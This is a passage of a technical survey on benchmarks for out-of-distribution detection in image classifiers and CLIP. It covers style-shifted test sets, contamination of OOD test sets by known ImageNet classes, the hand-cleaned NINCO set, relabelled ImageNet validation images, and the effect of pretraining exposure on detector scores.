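Full-spectrum evaluation adds covariate-shifted images of known classes to the ID side of the test and leaves the OOD side unchanged. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues take the shifted images from three datasets. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. ImageNet-R contains renderings of the classes such as art and cartoons, and ImageNet-V2 contains new photographs collected by the original ImageNet procedure. The full-spectrum idea is slightly older than their benchmark, but according to *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum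 Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), the first such benchmarks were small and not available to download. That paper used Zhang and colleagues' version to compare CLIP-based methods, including MCM and LoCoOp.

For most conventional detectors, near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1k fell by more than 10 percentage points. MSP dropped from 76.02% to 60.79%. MOS dropped the least, from 72.85% to 66.17%, perhaps because it first assigns images to broad groups such as animals and artefacts. Zhang and colleagues also found that training on artificially altered photographs helped. The best near-OOD result, 69.66%, came from combining AugMix, a training method of this kind, with a detector called SHE.

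Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for accepting the sketch. First, a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurred dog unknown. Second, a detector that rejects the blurred dog wastes the classifier's ability to recognise it. The second reason assumes that the classifier does recognise such images, but in their full-spectrum test the standard classifier's accuracy on known classes fell to 54.35%, from 76.18% on ordinary photographs. Someone who mainly wants to avoid wrong labels could reasonably prefer to reject many of the altered images.

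That preference calls for a different test, called failure detection, in which the detector should accept an image only if the classifier labels it correctly. A full-spectrum score is useful for finding new classes but can mislead someone who wants to prevent errors.

### Detecting the style instead of the class

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD* to find out which of the two kinds of shift a detector responds to. The dataset has 31,807 images of 637 unknown classes from ImageNet-21k. The known classes are those of ImageNet-1k, which comes from the same source, so the known and unknown photographs look similar. Yang and colleagues removed every class above or below a known class in WordNet, as well as everything under "organism", where the hierarchy is unreliable. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand and six hours reviewing the images. The dataset is unusually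 clean, but it contains no animals or plants, so it cannot test whether a detector distinguishes a dalmatian from a Great Pyrenees.

They ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. These are some of the average AUROCs:

| Detector | ImageNet vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet vs ImageNet-OOD | Sketches of known classes vs ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
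| Max-Logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 39.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% |

On OpenImage-O, which comes from a different source, the four newer detectors beat MSP by 3.0 to 5.5 percentage points. On ImageNet-OOD their advantage is at most 0.7 points, and ASH-B does slightly worse than MSP. The last column shows how often a detector rates a sketch of a known class as more familiar than a photograph of an unknown one. All the figures are below 50%, so these detectors usually got the order wrong, and the newer ones did so more often than MSP.

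Yang and colleagues tested whether distance from the training photographs could explain why detectors flagged sketches more readily than unknown objects. They used a separate network to measure each image's distance from its nearest neighbour in ImageNet-1k, then compared altered images of known classes with photographs of unknown classes at similar distances. ViM, Energy and another newer detector, ReAct, still flagged the altered images more readily.

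MSP, Energy, ViM and ReAct all gave one photograph of an ostrich a higher score than 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the photograph, the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence, which was higher than its confidence for 95.3% of those images. But the ostrich's ViM score was now higher than only 61.6% of them.

A network with random weights has not learned any classes, so a detector run on it should have an AUROC of about 50%. Detectors did score about 50% on ImageNet-OOD, but they classified blurred images as unknown and noisy ones as known. Some of their response to image quality therefore does not depend on training.

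In failure detection, MSP beat the newer detectors in every comparison. For ordinary ImageNet photographs against ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC was 86.9%, versus 84.1% for Max-Logit. Yang and colleagues traced Max-Logit's small advantage in finding new classes to known images that the classifier had mislabelled. Max-Logit gave these images higher scores, which helps find new classes but makes the classifier's errors harder to catch.

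### Changing the style on both sides

The ImageNet-OOD experiments used conventional classifiers, so the results may not apply to CLIP, which learned from a much wider range of images. ImageNet-FS-X provides more direct evidence. In an ordinary full-spectrum test, only the known images include cartoons and corrupted pictures. To build ImageNet-FS-X, Noda and colleagues instead applied the class split of ImageNet-X to ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C. The test therefore includes cartoons of dogs from both known and unknown classes, and a detector can't tell which to reject from style alone.

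All nine methods scored lower than on ImageNet-X, by between 3.7 and 7.3 percentage points. CLIP's broad pretraining did not fully protect its detectors from changes in style. Noda and colleagues say that few-shot methods lost more, which they attribute to learning from a few images of one style. The scores only weakly support this. The average loss was 5.9 points for the four few-shot methods and 5.3 for the five zero-shot ones, and the largest loss was for CLIPN, a zero-shot method.

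Their third benchmark, Wilds-FS-X, uses pictures from two practical applications:

- **iWildCam** contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. The known classes are 91 animal classes chosen at random. The unknown ones are 90 other animal classes and a class for frames with no animal. The style changes because some of the test cameras are in new locations.
- **FMoW** contains satellite images of 62 types of building and land use, of which 31 are known and 31 unknown. The style changes because the test includes images from different years.

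On FMoW, no method did much better than guessing, with AUROCs ranging from 51.37% to CoOp's 56.44%. Zero-shot CLIP classified only about a fifth of the images from the known classes correctly, so it had little basis for detecting buildings outside the listed types.

Few-shot training improved classification but often did not improve detection. CoOp can be compared directly because Noda and colleagues scored its images with MCM. The accuracy figures below are for images from the same camera locations or years as the training data.

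| | iWildCam accuracy | iWildCam AUROC | FMoW accuracy | FMoW AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM, no training | 7.63% | 76.42% | 20.14% | 52.80% |
| CoOp, 16 images per class | 40.79% | 71.35% | 37.97% | 56.44% |

On the wildlife photographs, accuracy rose more than fivefold while AUROC fell by five points. Compared with GL-MCM, the score it uses, LoCoOp also raised accuracy, to 45.43%, and lowered AUROC, from 72.46% to 65.50%. On satellite images, both measures improved, but detection remained poor.

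MCM's AUROC of 76% is surprising, because CLIP identified only one animal in thirteen correctly. The frames without animals may explain it. A detector that checks only whether a frame contains an animal would reject them without recognising any species. Separate results for empty frames and unlisted animals would show whether this is the explanation, and they would matter to a biologist hoping to find a new species.

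The order of the methods changed again. NegLabel rose from eighth on ImageNet-X to first on iWildCam, while NegPrompt fell from first to last. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks, calculated as before, is −0.43. With nine methods this could be chance, but there is no sign that ImageNet-X predicts performance on wildlife cameras better than the common sets do.

### What splitting one dataset controls

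Splitting one dataset into known and unknown classes gives both sets of images the same source and collection procedure. A detector then cannot succeed just by separating snapshots from close-ups of fabric. A good result on ImageNet-X is therefore better evidence that a detector responds to an image's class than a good result on Textures is.

The control is not perfect, because objects have typical surroundings. Fish appear in water and aeroplanes in the sky, whether their class is known or unknown. Ming and colleagues tested for this with birds on land and water backgrounds as the known images, and similar backgrounds without birds as the unknown ones. MCM, using CLIP without fine-tuning, had an FPR95 of 5.87%, while a classifier fine-tuned on the bird images and scored with MSP had 39.57%. So background can mislead a detector even when the known and unknown images have similar scenery.

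Several things about a split remain artificial:

- **The list of names.** Few people would list half of the dog breeds in ImageNet and leave out the rest. Real lists usually have a purpose, such as all the animals that a farm keeps, and the unknown classes are what happens to turn up besides them.
- **The unknown images.** Every unknown class is one that the makers of ImageNet considered worth collecting. Accidental photographs, unusual machines and objects without a common name are missing.
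- **The proportions.** Half of the images in ImageNet-X are unknown. AUROC does not depend on this share, but the number of false alarms that a user sees does.
- **The particular division.** A different division would put other breeds on the known side. Results from several random splits would show how much the order of the methods depends on one of them.

Splitting also halves the number of known classes, which Zhang and colleagues objected to. The objection is weaker for ImageNet-X, which has 500 known classes, than for splits of CIFAR-10, but a method that works with 500 class names may still struggle with 1,000.

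### What papers of 2026 still use

Newer benchmarks have not displaced Huang and Li's four sets. *Debiased Negative Mining* reports its main results on them. *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background* (2026) also reports results on all four, and *Not All Layers Are Equal* (2026), a CLIP paper from September, cites them together with Huang and Li's article. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses them for its far-OOD test and ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 for its near-OOD test. These few papers cannot show how common the practice is.

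They are worth keeping because a new method needs older results for comparison, but the gains are small. *Vision Also You Need* reports an average improvement over EOE of 0.23% in AUROC on ImageNet-1k. In *Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the average AUROC of CoOp trained on one image per class had a standard deviation of 0.24 percentage points over three runs. The methods are different, but a gain this small could easily disappear when somebody repeats the experiment.

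*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus: Why Zero-Shot OOD Detector Rankings Do Not Transfer* (2026) varies the known dataset and tests two newer models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core, as well as CLIP. It labels iNaturalist as far-OOD throughout, but FPR95 on iNaturalist with CLIP ranges from 0.9% to 100% across the settings in its tables.

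## Checking the test images for known objects

A test of OOD detection is only fair if the OOD images contain none of the known classes. Many images in the popular test sets for ImageNet fail this condition, a problem called ID contamination. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the common sets and found that more than half of those from Places showed something from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A detector that accepts such an image may have recognised the object correctly, but the test counts this as an error.

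### How known objects get into a test set

In categorical contamination, the test class itself overlaps with a known class. Places has a class called "hayfield", and ImageNet has one called "hay". Places also has "underwater", whose pictures mostly show coral reefs and scuba divers, both of which are ImageNet classes. Huang and Li had picked their 50 Places categories by hand to avoid such overlaps, which are evidently hard to spot.

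In incidental contamination, the test class is unknown, but a known object also appears in the picture. A photograph of the sky may include an aeroplane, and a table knife often lies next to a plate. Images in the "striped" class of Textures often show the stripes of a zebra. Comparing class names cannot reveal these cases.

Test sets drawn from ImageNet-21k suffer from both kinds. ImageNet-21k contains "rainbow lorikeet" and "king vulture", while ImageNet-1k has "lorikeet" and "vulture". WordNet does not reliably identify such overlaps. For instance, it places "police dog" neither above nor below any other dog class, yet most of the pictures in that class show German shepherds. This is one reason the classes in ImageNet-OOD were chosen by hand, which took many hours.

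### What a perfect detector would score

The effect on FPR95 is easy to work out. Let $p$ be the share of test images that contain a known object, $a$ the share of those images that the detector accepts, and $f$ the share of true unknowns that it accepts. Then

$$\text{FPR95}=p\,a+(1-p)\,f$$

A perfect detector would reject every true unknown, so $f=0$. Its threshold accepts 95% of ordinary ID images. If images with a known object score like ordinary ID images, even when the object is in the background, then $a=0.95$ and the perfect detector has an FPR95 of $0.95p$. For Places this is $0.95\times59.5\%\approx56.5\%$.

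Under the same assumption, contamination also limits AUROC. When a contaminated test image scores like an ID image, even the best detector ranks it correctly against an ID image 50% of the time instead of 100%. The highest possible AUROC is therefore $1-p/2$.

| Test set | Images with a known object | Perfect detector's FPR95 | Perfect detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 70.3% |
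| Species | 57.0% | 54.2% | 71.5% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 39.5% | 79.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% | 87.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% | 97.6% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2.4% | 98.8% |

The first column comes from the audit by Bitterwolf and colleagues, who excluded unclear images from the calculation (at most 6.7% of a sample). The other two columns are calculated from the formulas. Species is a large collection of iNaturalist photos of organisms, and its biggest group, fungi, largely coincides with ImageNet's "mushroom" class. The audit did not cover SUN, the fourth of Huang and Li's sets, but it may well have a similar problem because it also consists of scenes.

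SSB-hard makes up most of the near-OOD images in *OpenOOD v1.5* and most of the "hard" images in Noda and colleagues' comparison, so contamination may explain part of the difficulty of both sets of images.

### CLIP does better than perfect

These limits can be compared with Ming and colleagues' published results for MCM on the same two subsets, with ImageNet-1k as the known classes.

| | Places FPR95 | Places AUROC | Textures FPR95 | Textures AUROC |
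|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector, if $a=0.95$ | 56.5% | 70.3% | 24.3% | 87.2% |
| MCM, base CLIP | 44.69% | 89.77% | 57.77% | 86.11% |
| MCM, large CLIP | 35.42% | 92.00% | 59.88% | 84.88% |

On Places, both versions of CLIP beat the supposedly perfect detector by a wide margin, so the assumption must be wrong for MCM on this dataset. Pictures of scenes that contain a known object must score lower than ordinary ImageNet pictures. This is plausible because ImageNet's photographs came from web searches for the class names, so the object is usually prominent, whereas a pole beside a road takes up little of the picture. A small object also has little influence on MCM's single embedding of the whole image.

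With the large version of CLIP, MCM accepted 35.42% of the Places images. Even if all of these contained a known object, they would make up only about 60% of the images that do, so MCM must have rejected at least 40% of the images with known objects. The estimate that 59.5% of the images contain a known object comes from a sample of 400 and is uncertain by about five percentage points. At the lower end of that range, the minimum share rejected would still be about 35%.

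A lower FPR95 on Places is therefore ambiguous, because the detector may be rejecting more true unknowns or overlooking more known objects. The large version of CLIP lowers FPR95 from 44.69% to 35.42%, but without separate results for the clean and contaminated images, nobody can tell how much of that gain is real.

In Textures, by contrast, only 25.6% of the images contain known objects, so contamination alone cannot explain an FPR95 of 57.77%. Even if MCM with the base version of CLIP had accepted every contaminated image, it would still have accepted about 43% of the true unknowns, which shows that it is poor at rejecting close-ups of patterns.

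### When the better model gets the worse score

Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the unfairness with two classifiers, a Vision Transformer (ViT) and the weaker ResNet-50. Both use MSP as the score, and the threshold happens to be 38% for both. One test image shows an empty desert road with a pole beside it. The ViT confidently labels the image "pole", an ImageNet class, and the test counts this as a false positive. ResNet-50 has low confidence in every class, so it rejects the image, which the test counts as correct. Another image shows a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. The ViT identifies the oranges. ResNet-50 wrongly predicts "squirrel monkey", but its confidence is low enough that it rejects the image, which again counts as correct.

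The formula above shows how such cases can reverse a ranking. Suppose that a strong detector accepts 90% of the contaminated Places images and 20% of the true unknowns, while a weak one accepts 60% and 40%. Their FPR95 values are

$$0.595\times0.9+0.405\times0.2\approx61.7\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.595\times0.6+0.405\times0.4\approx51.9\%$$

The weak detector looks ten points better although it lets through twice as many true unknowns.

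The measured effect was less dramatic but still large. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared MSP with the Mahalanobis score on a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, before and after they removed the contaminated images:

| FPR95 | Places before | Places after | Species before | Species after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.5% | 39.9% | 66.2% | 40.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 58.3% | 32.0% | 49.5% | 16.3% |

The two scores look almost equal on the original Places images, but the Mahalanobis score leads by nearly eight points after cleaning. On Species, more than 85% of its apparent false positives contained a known object.

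These results also allow a rough check on the assumption that $a=0.95$. Solving the formula for $a$ with the Places figures, and ignoring the unclear images, gives about 73% for MSP and 76% for Mahalanobis. So conventional detectors also accept contaminated images less often than ordinary ID images. At those rates, a detector that rejected every true unknown would have an FPR95 of around 44% on Places instead of 56.5%. Even 44% is higher than the 35.42% of MCM with the large version of CLIP.

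### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that automatic filtering cannot produce a test set that is both clean and difficult, because the filter would need to be the detector that the test is meant to evaluate. They built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") by hand, with 5,879 images in 64 classes. Of these classes, 35 come from Species, seven are dishes from Food-101 and three come from Places. The rest come from other datasets and from websites such as Flickr.

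NINCO first checked whether each candidate class was really unknown, meaning that it fell outside *every* name of *every* ImageNet class. An ImageNet class often has several names that are meant to be synonyms, but its pictures may fit only some of them. One class is called "orangutan, orang, orangutang, *Pongo pygmaeus*". The Latin name refers only to the Bornean species, so a Sumatran orangutan could count as unknown under that name alone. NINCO excludes it because it fits the word "orangutan". The northern elephant seal counts as unknown because it lacks the external ears of a sea lion, which is a known class.

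They then inspected every image themselves, with a ViT's top five predictions on the screen to remind them of the 1,000 classes. They removed an image if a known object was even partly visible, or if they could not tell whether one was. They also removed images that did not show the supposed unknown, such as photographs of animal tracks. The on-screen predictions may have introduced a slight bias, since people are more likely to notice a known object when its class is among the predictions.

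Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for challenging classes, so the test was still hard with clean images. They computed FPR95 for each class and averaged the 64 results. The best combination, a ViT with the Mahalanobis score, averaged 27.5%, but its results varied widely by class. It accepted no pictures of the California pitcher plant, 84% of the doughnuts, which it tended to confuse with bagels, and 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it confused with sea lions. MCM averaged 79.8% with a base version of CLIP and 67.1% with a large one, compared with 60.0% and 51.8% on the cleaned samples of the older test sets. Given only the class names, CLIP did clearly worse on NINCO than classifiers trained on ImageNet.

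NINCO comes with synthetic images for simple checks, including plain black, white and grey frames that a broken or covered camera might produce. Several detectors that did well on photographs accepted all of the black frames. An average over natural images would not reveal this, so Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest reporting how many of the 17 checks a detector fails, counting an FPR95 above 10% as a failure.

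### Does an orange in the background matter?

NINCO counts an image as OOD only if it contains no known object anywhere. For many tasks, this is not what the user means by OOD. Somebody who sorts wildlife photographs by their main subject would want the flying fox image rejected even if it also contains oranges. For that user, the ViT made a mistake by classifying the image by the fruit instead of the animal, while ResNet-50 correctly rejected it, though for a poor reason.

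The strict rule is still safe for choosing OOD test images, because a picture with no known object is OOD whether the task concerns the main subject or everything in the frame. NINCO leaves out the picture of the flying fox with oranges rather than counting it as known. In the GL-MCM experiments, however, pictures that mixed known and unknown objects counted as ID.

Real unknown objects rarely appear against an empty background, though. Because NINCO leaves out mixed pictures, a good result on it does not show how the detector will handle the wildlife photographer's cluttered ones. A test for that user should keep the mixed pictures as a separate group and report how many of them the detector accepts. A high number could be good or bad, depending on the task.

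It would also need a workable definition of the main subject. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, when they relabelled ImageNet's validation images. They first asked annotators to mark every visible object, but the labels came to depend on how hard each person looked. People found things like a sock a few dozen pixels across in a picture of a fountain, recognisable only from context after zooming in. The rule was then changed to objects that stand out on first viewing. Annotators could also mark an object as "dominant" if people notice it immediately, whatever its size. For example, a small hockey puck is dominant in one picture, while a doormat that fills most of the frame in another is not.

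The 59.5% for Places would be lower under a rule like this, but it is hard to guess by how much because the audit does not separate prominent objects from background ones. Pictures of hayfields would count as containing a known object under any rule, because hay is their main subject.

### Errors among the known images

The ID images in a test can also be mislabeled. Nearly all ImageNet tests take their known images from the 50,000 validation images, whose labels date from 2012. Volkov and colleagues had seven trained annotators relabel all of them, with suggestions from several models. In the resulting dataset, ReImageNet, 33.3% of the images have more than one label. According to the new labels, about 12% of the original labels are incorrect, including those of the 1,886 images (3.8%) that show no ImageNet class.

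The last figure is not settled. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which covers an earlier stage of the work on 625 classes, puts the share at about 5%. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) counted 2,597 images that ReImageNet assigned to no class and built a new OOD test from some of them. The figures may differ because the annotators were still verifying their work.

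It would be a mistake to read the 2,597 as images without a known object. The annotators had marked 2,123 of them "uncertain" and only 474 as showing no ImageNet class. When Rozumnyi and colleagues checked them again, they found:

| ReImageNet's verdict | Truly unknown | Contains a known class | Still ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet class (474) | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Uncertain (2,123) | 450 | 765 | 908 |
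| Total (2,597) | 655 | 962 | 980 |

So between 655 and 1,635 of these images do not belong on the ID side, depending on how the ambiguous ones are counted. That is 1.3% to 3.3% of the validation set, far less than the contamination of Places or SSB-hard, so the effect on FPR95 is modest. To accept 95% of 50,000 images, a detector must accept 47,500. If it correctly rejects 655 unknown images, it must accept 47,500 of the other 49,345, which is 96.3%. With 1,635 unknown images, the figure rises to 98.2%. The threshold is therefore somewhat lower than intended, and the detector accepts a few more OOD images.

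Most of the other wrong labels do no harm in an ordinary test. For example, one picture of a sidewinder, a North American snake, is labeled as a Saharan horned viper, which looks almost the same. Both are ImageNet classes, so the picture is ID either way.

Similar classes, such as the sidewinder and the viper, matter more when researchers split ImageNet into known and unknown classes, as in ImageNet-X, because one might be known and the other unknown. Pictures with several classes are a bigger worry. If an even split assigned the additional classes in those pictures at random, at least a sixth of the "unknown" pictures would also show a known class. This estimate is rough, partly because some of the double labels describe a single object, such as a wool cardigan. But it suggests that splitting a dataset, which removes differences in source and style, does not remove contamination. Researchers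 can use the new labels to check for known classes in the "unknown" pictures.

### A checking procedure

The experience with NINCO and ReImageNet suggests an order of work for anyone who builds or reuses a test set.

1. Compare the class names. Look for test classes that equal, contain or fall under a known class, using all the synonyms and not only the first name. Look at the known pictures as well, because names can mislead. ImageNet's "tiger cat", according to Volkov and colleagues, contains striped tabbies, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. This step is cheap and can remove whole classes, but it misses every incidental object.
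2. Inspect the images. Decide first whether a known object anywhere disqualifies a picture or only a prominent one, and write the rule down. Nobody remembers 1,000 classes, so it helps to show a model's best guesses, preferably from a model that will not take the test. If the set is too large to inspect completely, a random sample of 400 gives the share of contaminated images to within about five percentage points. That is enough to show that a set has a problem, but not to clean it.
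3. Set aside the ambiguous cases. White cream on somebody's skin may be sunscreen or body paint, and the picture may not settle which. "Unsure" should be a separate answer from "no known class", and even a confident "no known class" needs a second opinion, since 197 of ReImageNet's 474 turned out to contain one. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two people judge each image independently, brought in a third when they disagreed, and excluded the image if the three could not reach a consensus.
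4. Report the results before and after cleaning. The original figure allows comparison with older papers, and the cleaned one is better evidence about true unknowns. The share of removed images that the detector accepted is worth reporting too, because it shows whether a low FPR95 came from rejecting unknown objects or from overlooking known ones. Bitterwolf and colleagues released 2,715 cleaned images from eleven older test sets, so for those sets a researcher can add the second figure without inspecting anything.

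## Asking whether the model has already seen the unknown classes

A test set with no known objects can still contain many things that appeared in the model's pretraining data. CLIP's training images almost certainly included Great Pyrenees dogs and hayfields. Researchers call this leakage, but they also use the word for other problems with different consequences.

Suppose a test uses a photograph of a Great Pyrenees as an unknown image. Leakage can then mean that:

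1. the pretraining data contained that very photograph;
2. the pretraining data contained other photographs of the breed;
3. somebody fitted the detector on examples of known images that included the breed.

Which of these matters depends on how one defines the task.

| What happened | Training-data definition | Label-set definition |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph was in the pretraining data | The image is ID, so the test is wrong | The image is still OOD, but the result may not hold for new photographs |
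| Other photographs of the breed were in the pretraining data | The image is probably ID, so the test is wrong | The image is still OOD |
| The detector's known images included the breed | The image is ID, so the test is wrong | The test contradicts itself, because it treats the breed as both known and unknown |

The first two rows describe pretraining exposure, which is hard to avoid with a model like CLIP. The last row describes an error in how the test was built, whichever definition of out-of-distribution is used.

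### Does exposure spoil the benchmarks?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, argue that a model's earlier exposure to the unknown classes matters, and they expect two kinds of error. The model may rely on categories it has already learned and so mistake an unknown object for a known one. A method that uses negative descriptions, such as "a photo without a dog", may also identify the unknown objects instead of inferring that they are unfamiliar, which would inflate its score. They recommend replacing the everyday objects in benchmarks with specialised material such as pathology slides and satellite images.

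One of these errors lowers a detector's score and the other raises it. Li, Zhang and colleagues do not measure either error or the overlap itself. Their argument is a good reason to suspect that scores are distorted, but it does not establish by how much or in which direction.

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, use the label-set definition, under which a class is OOD if it falls outside the task the pretrained model is used for, even if the pretraining data included it. They therefore treat familiar unknowns as a normal part of the problem. A classifier on a public website will receive pictures from the web, which is also where the pretraining data came from, and a malicious user could submit such pictures on purpose.

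For most uses the reply seems right. The owner of a wildlife camera wants it to reject sheep even though CLIP was trained on images of sheep. A benchmark whose unknown classes were in CLIP's training data is therefore a reasonable test for that camera.

But the reply only supports claims about *unlisted* objects, not about objects that are new to the model, such as a device released after its training ended. CLIP might give such a device an embedding unlike that of any listed name, or one very close to that of the listed object it most resembles, and results on sheep are weak evidence about which will happen. Equally, the model's exposure to the test classes during training does not show that a detector would fail on new objects, so Li, Zhang and colleagues' criticism leaves that question open.

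### An experiment with familiar unknowns

Miyai and colleagues also tested whether it matters if the unknown classes are familiar from pretraining. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k, whose contents are public, and trained only a new final layer on the known classes from CIFAR-10, a procedure called linear probing. The familiar unknowns were validation and test photographs from ImageNet-30, excluding classes that overlap with CIFAR-10. The networks had been pretrained on other photographs of these classes. CIFAR-100 was one of the unfamiliar sets.

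Some of the networks had learned from ImageNet's labels. The others had used self-supervised methods, which learn from the images alone. With MSP as the score, the results included these:

| Network and pretraining | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 (unfamiliar) | AUROC, ImageNet-30 (familiar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels | 90.73% | 88.31% | 95.77% |
| ResNet-50, BYOL (no labels) | 92.15% | 86.64% | 86.02% |
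| ResNet-50, SwAV (no labels) | 91.93% | 84.98% | 81.05% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 (no labels) | 90.42% | 84.84% | 69.39% |
| Small Vision Transformer, labels | 92.52% | 90.67% | 98.16% |
| Small Vision Transformer, DINO (no labels) | 92.29% | 86.11% | 80.00% |

Networks trained with labels were better at detecting unknown classes they had already seen than ones they hadn't. The other networks were worse at detecting the classes they had seen, though BYOL only slightly. When CIFAR-100 supplied the known classes, MoCo v2 scored 49.23% on ImageNet-30, no better than guessing.

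Miyai and colleagues think the reason is how each kind of pretraining arranges the images. Training with labels pulls the images of a class together, so an unlisted class forms a compact cluster that the new final layer can leave outside the known classes. Self-supervised training leaves the same images scattered, and some land among the known classes. When the researchers retrained all the layers instead of only the last, the difference between the networks mostly disappeared. The AUROC on ImageNet-30 was then 97.09% for the ResNet-50 pretrained with labels and 93.04% for MoCo v2.

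The comparison between familiar and unfamiliar sets is flawed. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, and the researchers enlarged them to 224, so the known images and the unfamiliar unknowns were blurred while the familiar unknowns were sharp. Comparing the networks with one another is safer, because they were all tested on the same images. The gap between them also appears when the known classes come from Caltech-101, a set of ordinary photographs. In that test, the AUROC on 20 familiar classes was 97.52% for ResNet-50 trained with labels and 85.36% for MoCo v2.

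The blur matters even more for the remedy that Miyai and colleagues propose. They score an image by its distance from the $k$-th nearest training image of the known classes:

$$S(x)=-\lVert z-z_k\rVert_2$$

where $z$ and $z_k$ are the two embeddings, scaled to length one. This raised MoCo v2 from 69.39% to 100.00% on ImageNet-30. On CIFAR-100, where everything is equally blurred, it *lowered* the AUROC from 84.84% to 76.97%. Part of the perfect score may therefore come from telling sharp pictures from blurred ones. Some of the gain looks real, though, since with Caltech-101 the score rose from 85.36% to 96.36%.

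CLIP did badly in the same kind of test. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, a linear probe on CLIP's ResNet-50 reached 61.06% on ImageNet-30, against 95.77% for the network trained on ImageNet's labels. With CIFAR-100 and a larger Vision Transformer, CLIP classified more accurately, at 82.39% against 80.32%, but its AUROC was much lower, at 68.04% against 93.42%.

These results support the worry that a model will mistake unknown classes it has already seen for known ones. They also show that exposure alone is not enough to cause this mistake. CLIP failed, although Miyai and colleagues only assume it had seen the unknown classes, while the networks trained on ImageNet's labels had certainly seen them and did not fail in the same way. How a model was trained seems to matter more than whether it had seen the class. A linear probe also ignores class names, so these figures cannot be applied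 to MCM or NegLabel.

### How much of the test sets has CLIP seen?

Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's pretraining data for images from 35 datasets. The median overlap was 2.2% and the average 3.2%, and nine datasets had no detected overlap. Country211 had the most, at 21.5%. It comes from YFCC100M, a large photograph collection that also supplied part of CLIP's pretraining data.

A search found no similar audit of Huang and Li's four sets as the unknown images of an ImageNet benchmark, so it is unclear how many of the images in the most common test were already in CLIP's training data.

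One can at least estimate how much duplicates would matter. If a share $q$ of the OOD images are duplicates, then

$$\text{AUROC}=(1-q)\,A_{\text{new}}+q\,A_{\text{seen}}$$

where $A_{\text{new}}$ and $A_{\text{seen}}$ are the AUROCs on new and duplicated images. Suppose a detector scores 90% on new images and a perfect 100% on duplicates. With $q=3.2\%$ the total is 90.3%, and with $q=21.5\%$ it is 92.2%. At the average rate, duplicates could not account for NegLabel's lead of more than three points over MCM. Two detectors that run on the same copy of CLIP also share its exposure, so duplicates are a bigger concern when comparing different pretrained models.

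A model can see a class during pretraining without seeing copies of the test images, and it has probably seen nearly all classes of everyday objects. Searching for copies therefore cannot measure the effect of having seen the classes.

Exposure can also help a model recognise the known classes. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) compares several ImageNet-style test sets with LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images. It reports a strong correlation between a test image's similarity to its nearest neighbours in LAION and how accurately a model trained on LAION classifies it. Moving a benchmark to unusual material may therefore lower OOD scores by making the known classes harder to recognise, regardless of the unknown classes.

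### Textures, satellite images and eyes

In *COOkeD*, Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on two datasets outside what they call its "comfort zone". PatternNet contains satellite images of 38 types of land and landmark, 19 of which were treated as known. The Describable Textures Dataset contains images of 47 kinds of texture, 23 of which were treated as known. Images from the remaining classes in each dataset served as near-OOD examples.

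They compared zero-shot CLIP with a linear probe on CLIP's image embeddings and with ResNet-18, a small conventional network fine-tuned on the known classes. All three used MSP.

| | Satellite accuracy | Satellite near-OOD AUROC | Texture accuracy | Texture near-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 70.12% | 72.50% | 55.76% | 59.63% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.78% | 94.91% | 79.46% | 71.53% |
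| Linear probe on CLIP | 99.59% | 96.32% | 83.70% | 80.74% |

The small network beat zero-shot CLIP by 12 points on textures and 22 on satellite images. More elaborate zero-shot methods did not help much. On textures, MCM reached 61.84% and NegLabel 55.03% with the same version of CLIP.

The linear probe is strong evidence against the idea that CLIP can detect unknown objects only if it saw them in pretraining. The probe uses the same pretrained image encoder as zero-shot CLIP, so both had the same exposure to the unknown classes. Adding only labelled images of the *known* classes raised the AUROC by 21 points on textures and 24 on satellite images. CLIP's embeddings already held much of the information needed to separate known from unknown classes, but using the class names alone did not extract it.

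Weak recognition makes MSP and MCM less effective because both rely on one listed name standing out. If CLIP cannot tell a "banded" surface from a "lined" one, no name stands out even for a known texture, so known and unknown images receive similar scores. The same problem probably affects the satellite images in Wilds-FS-X.

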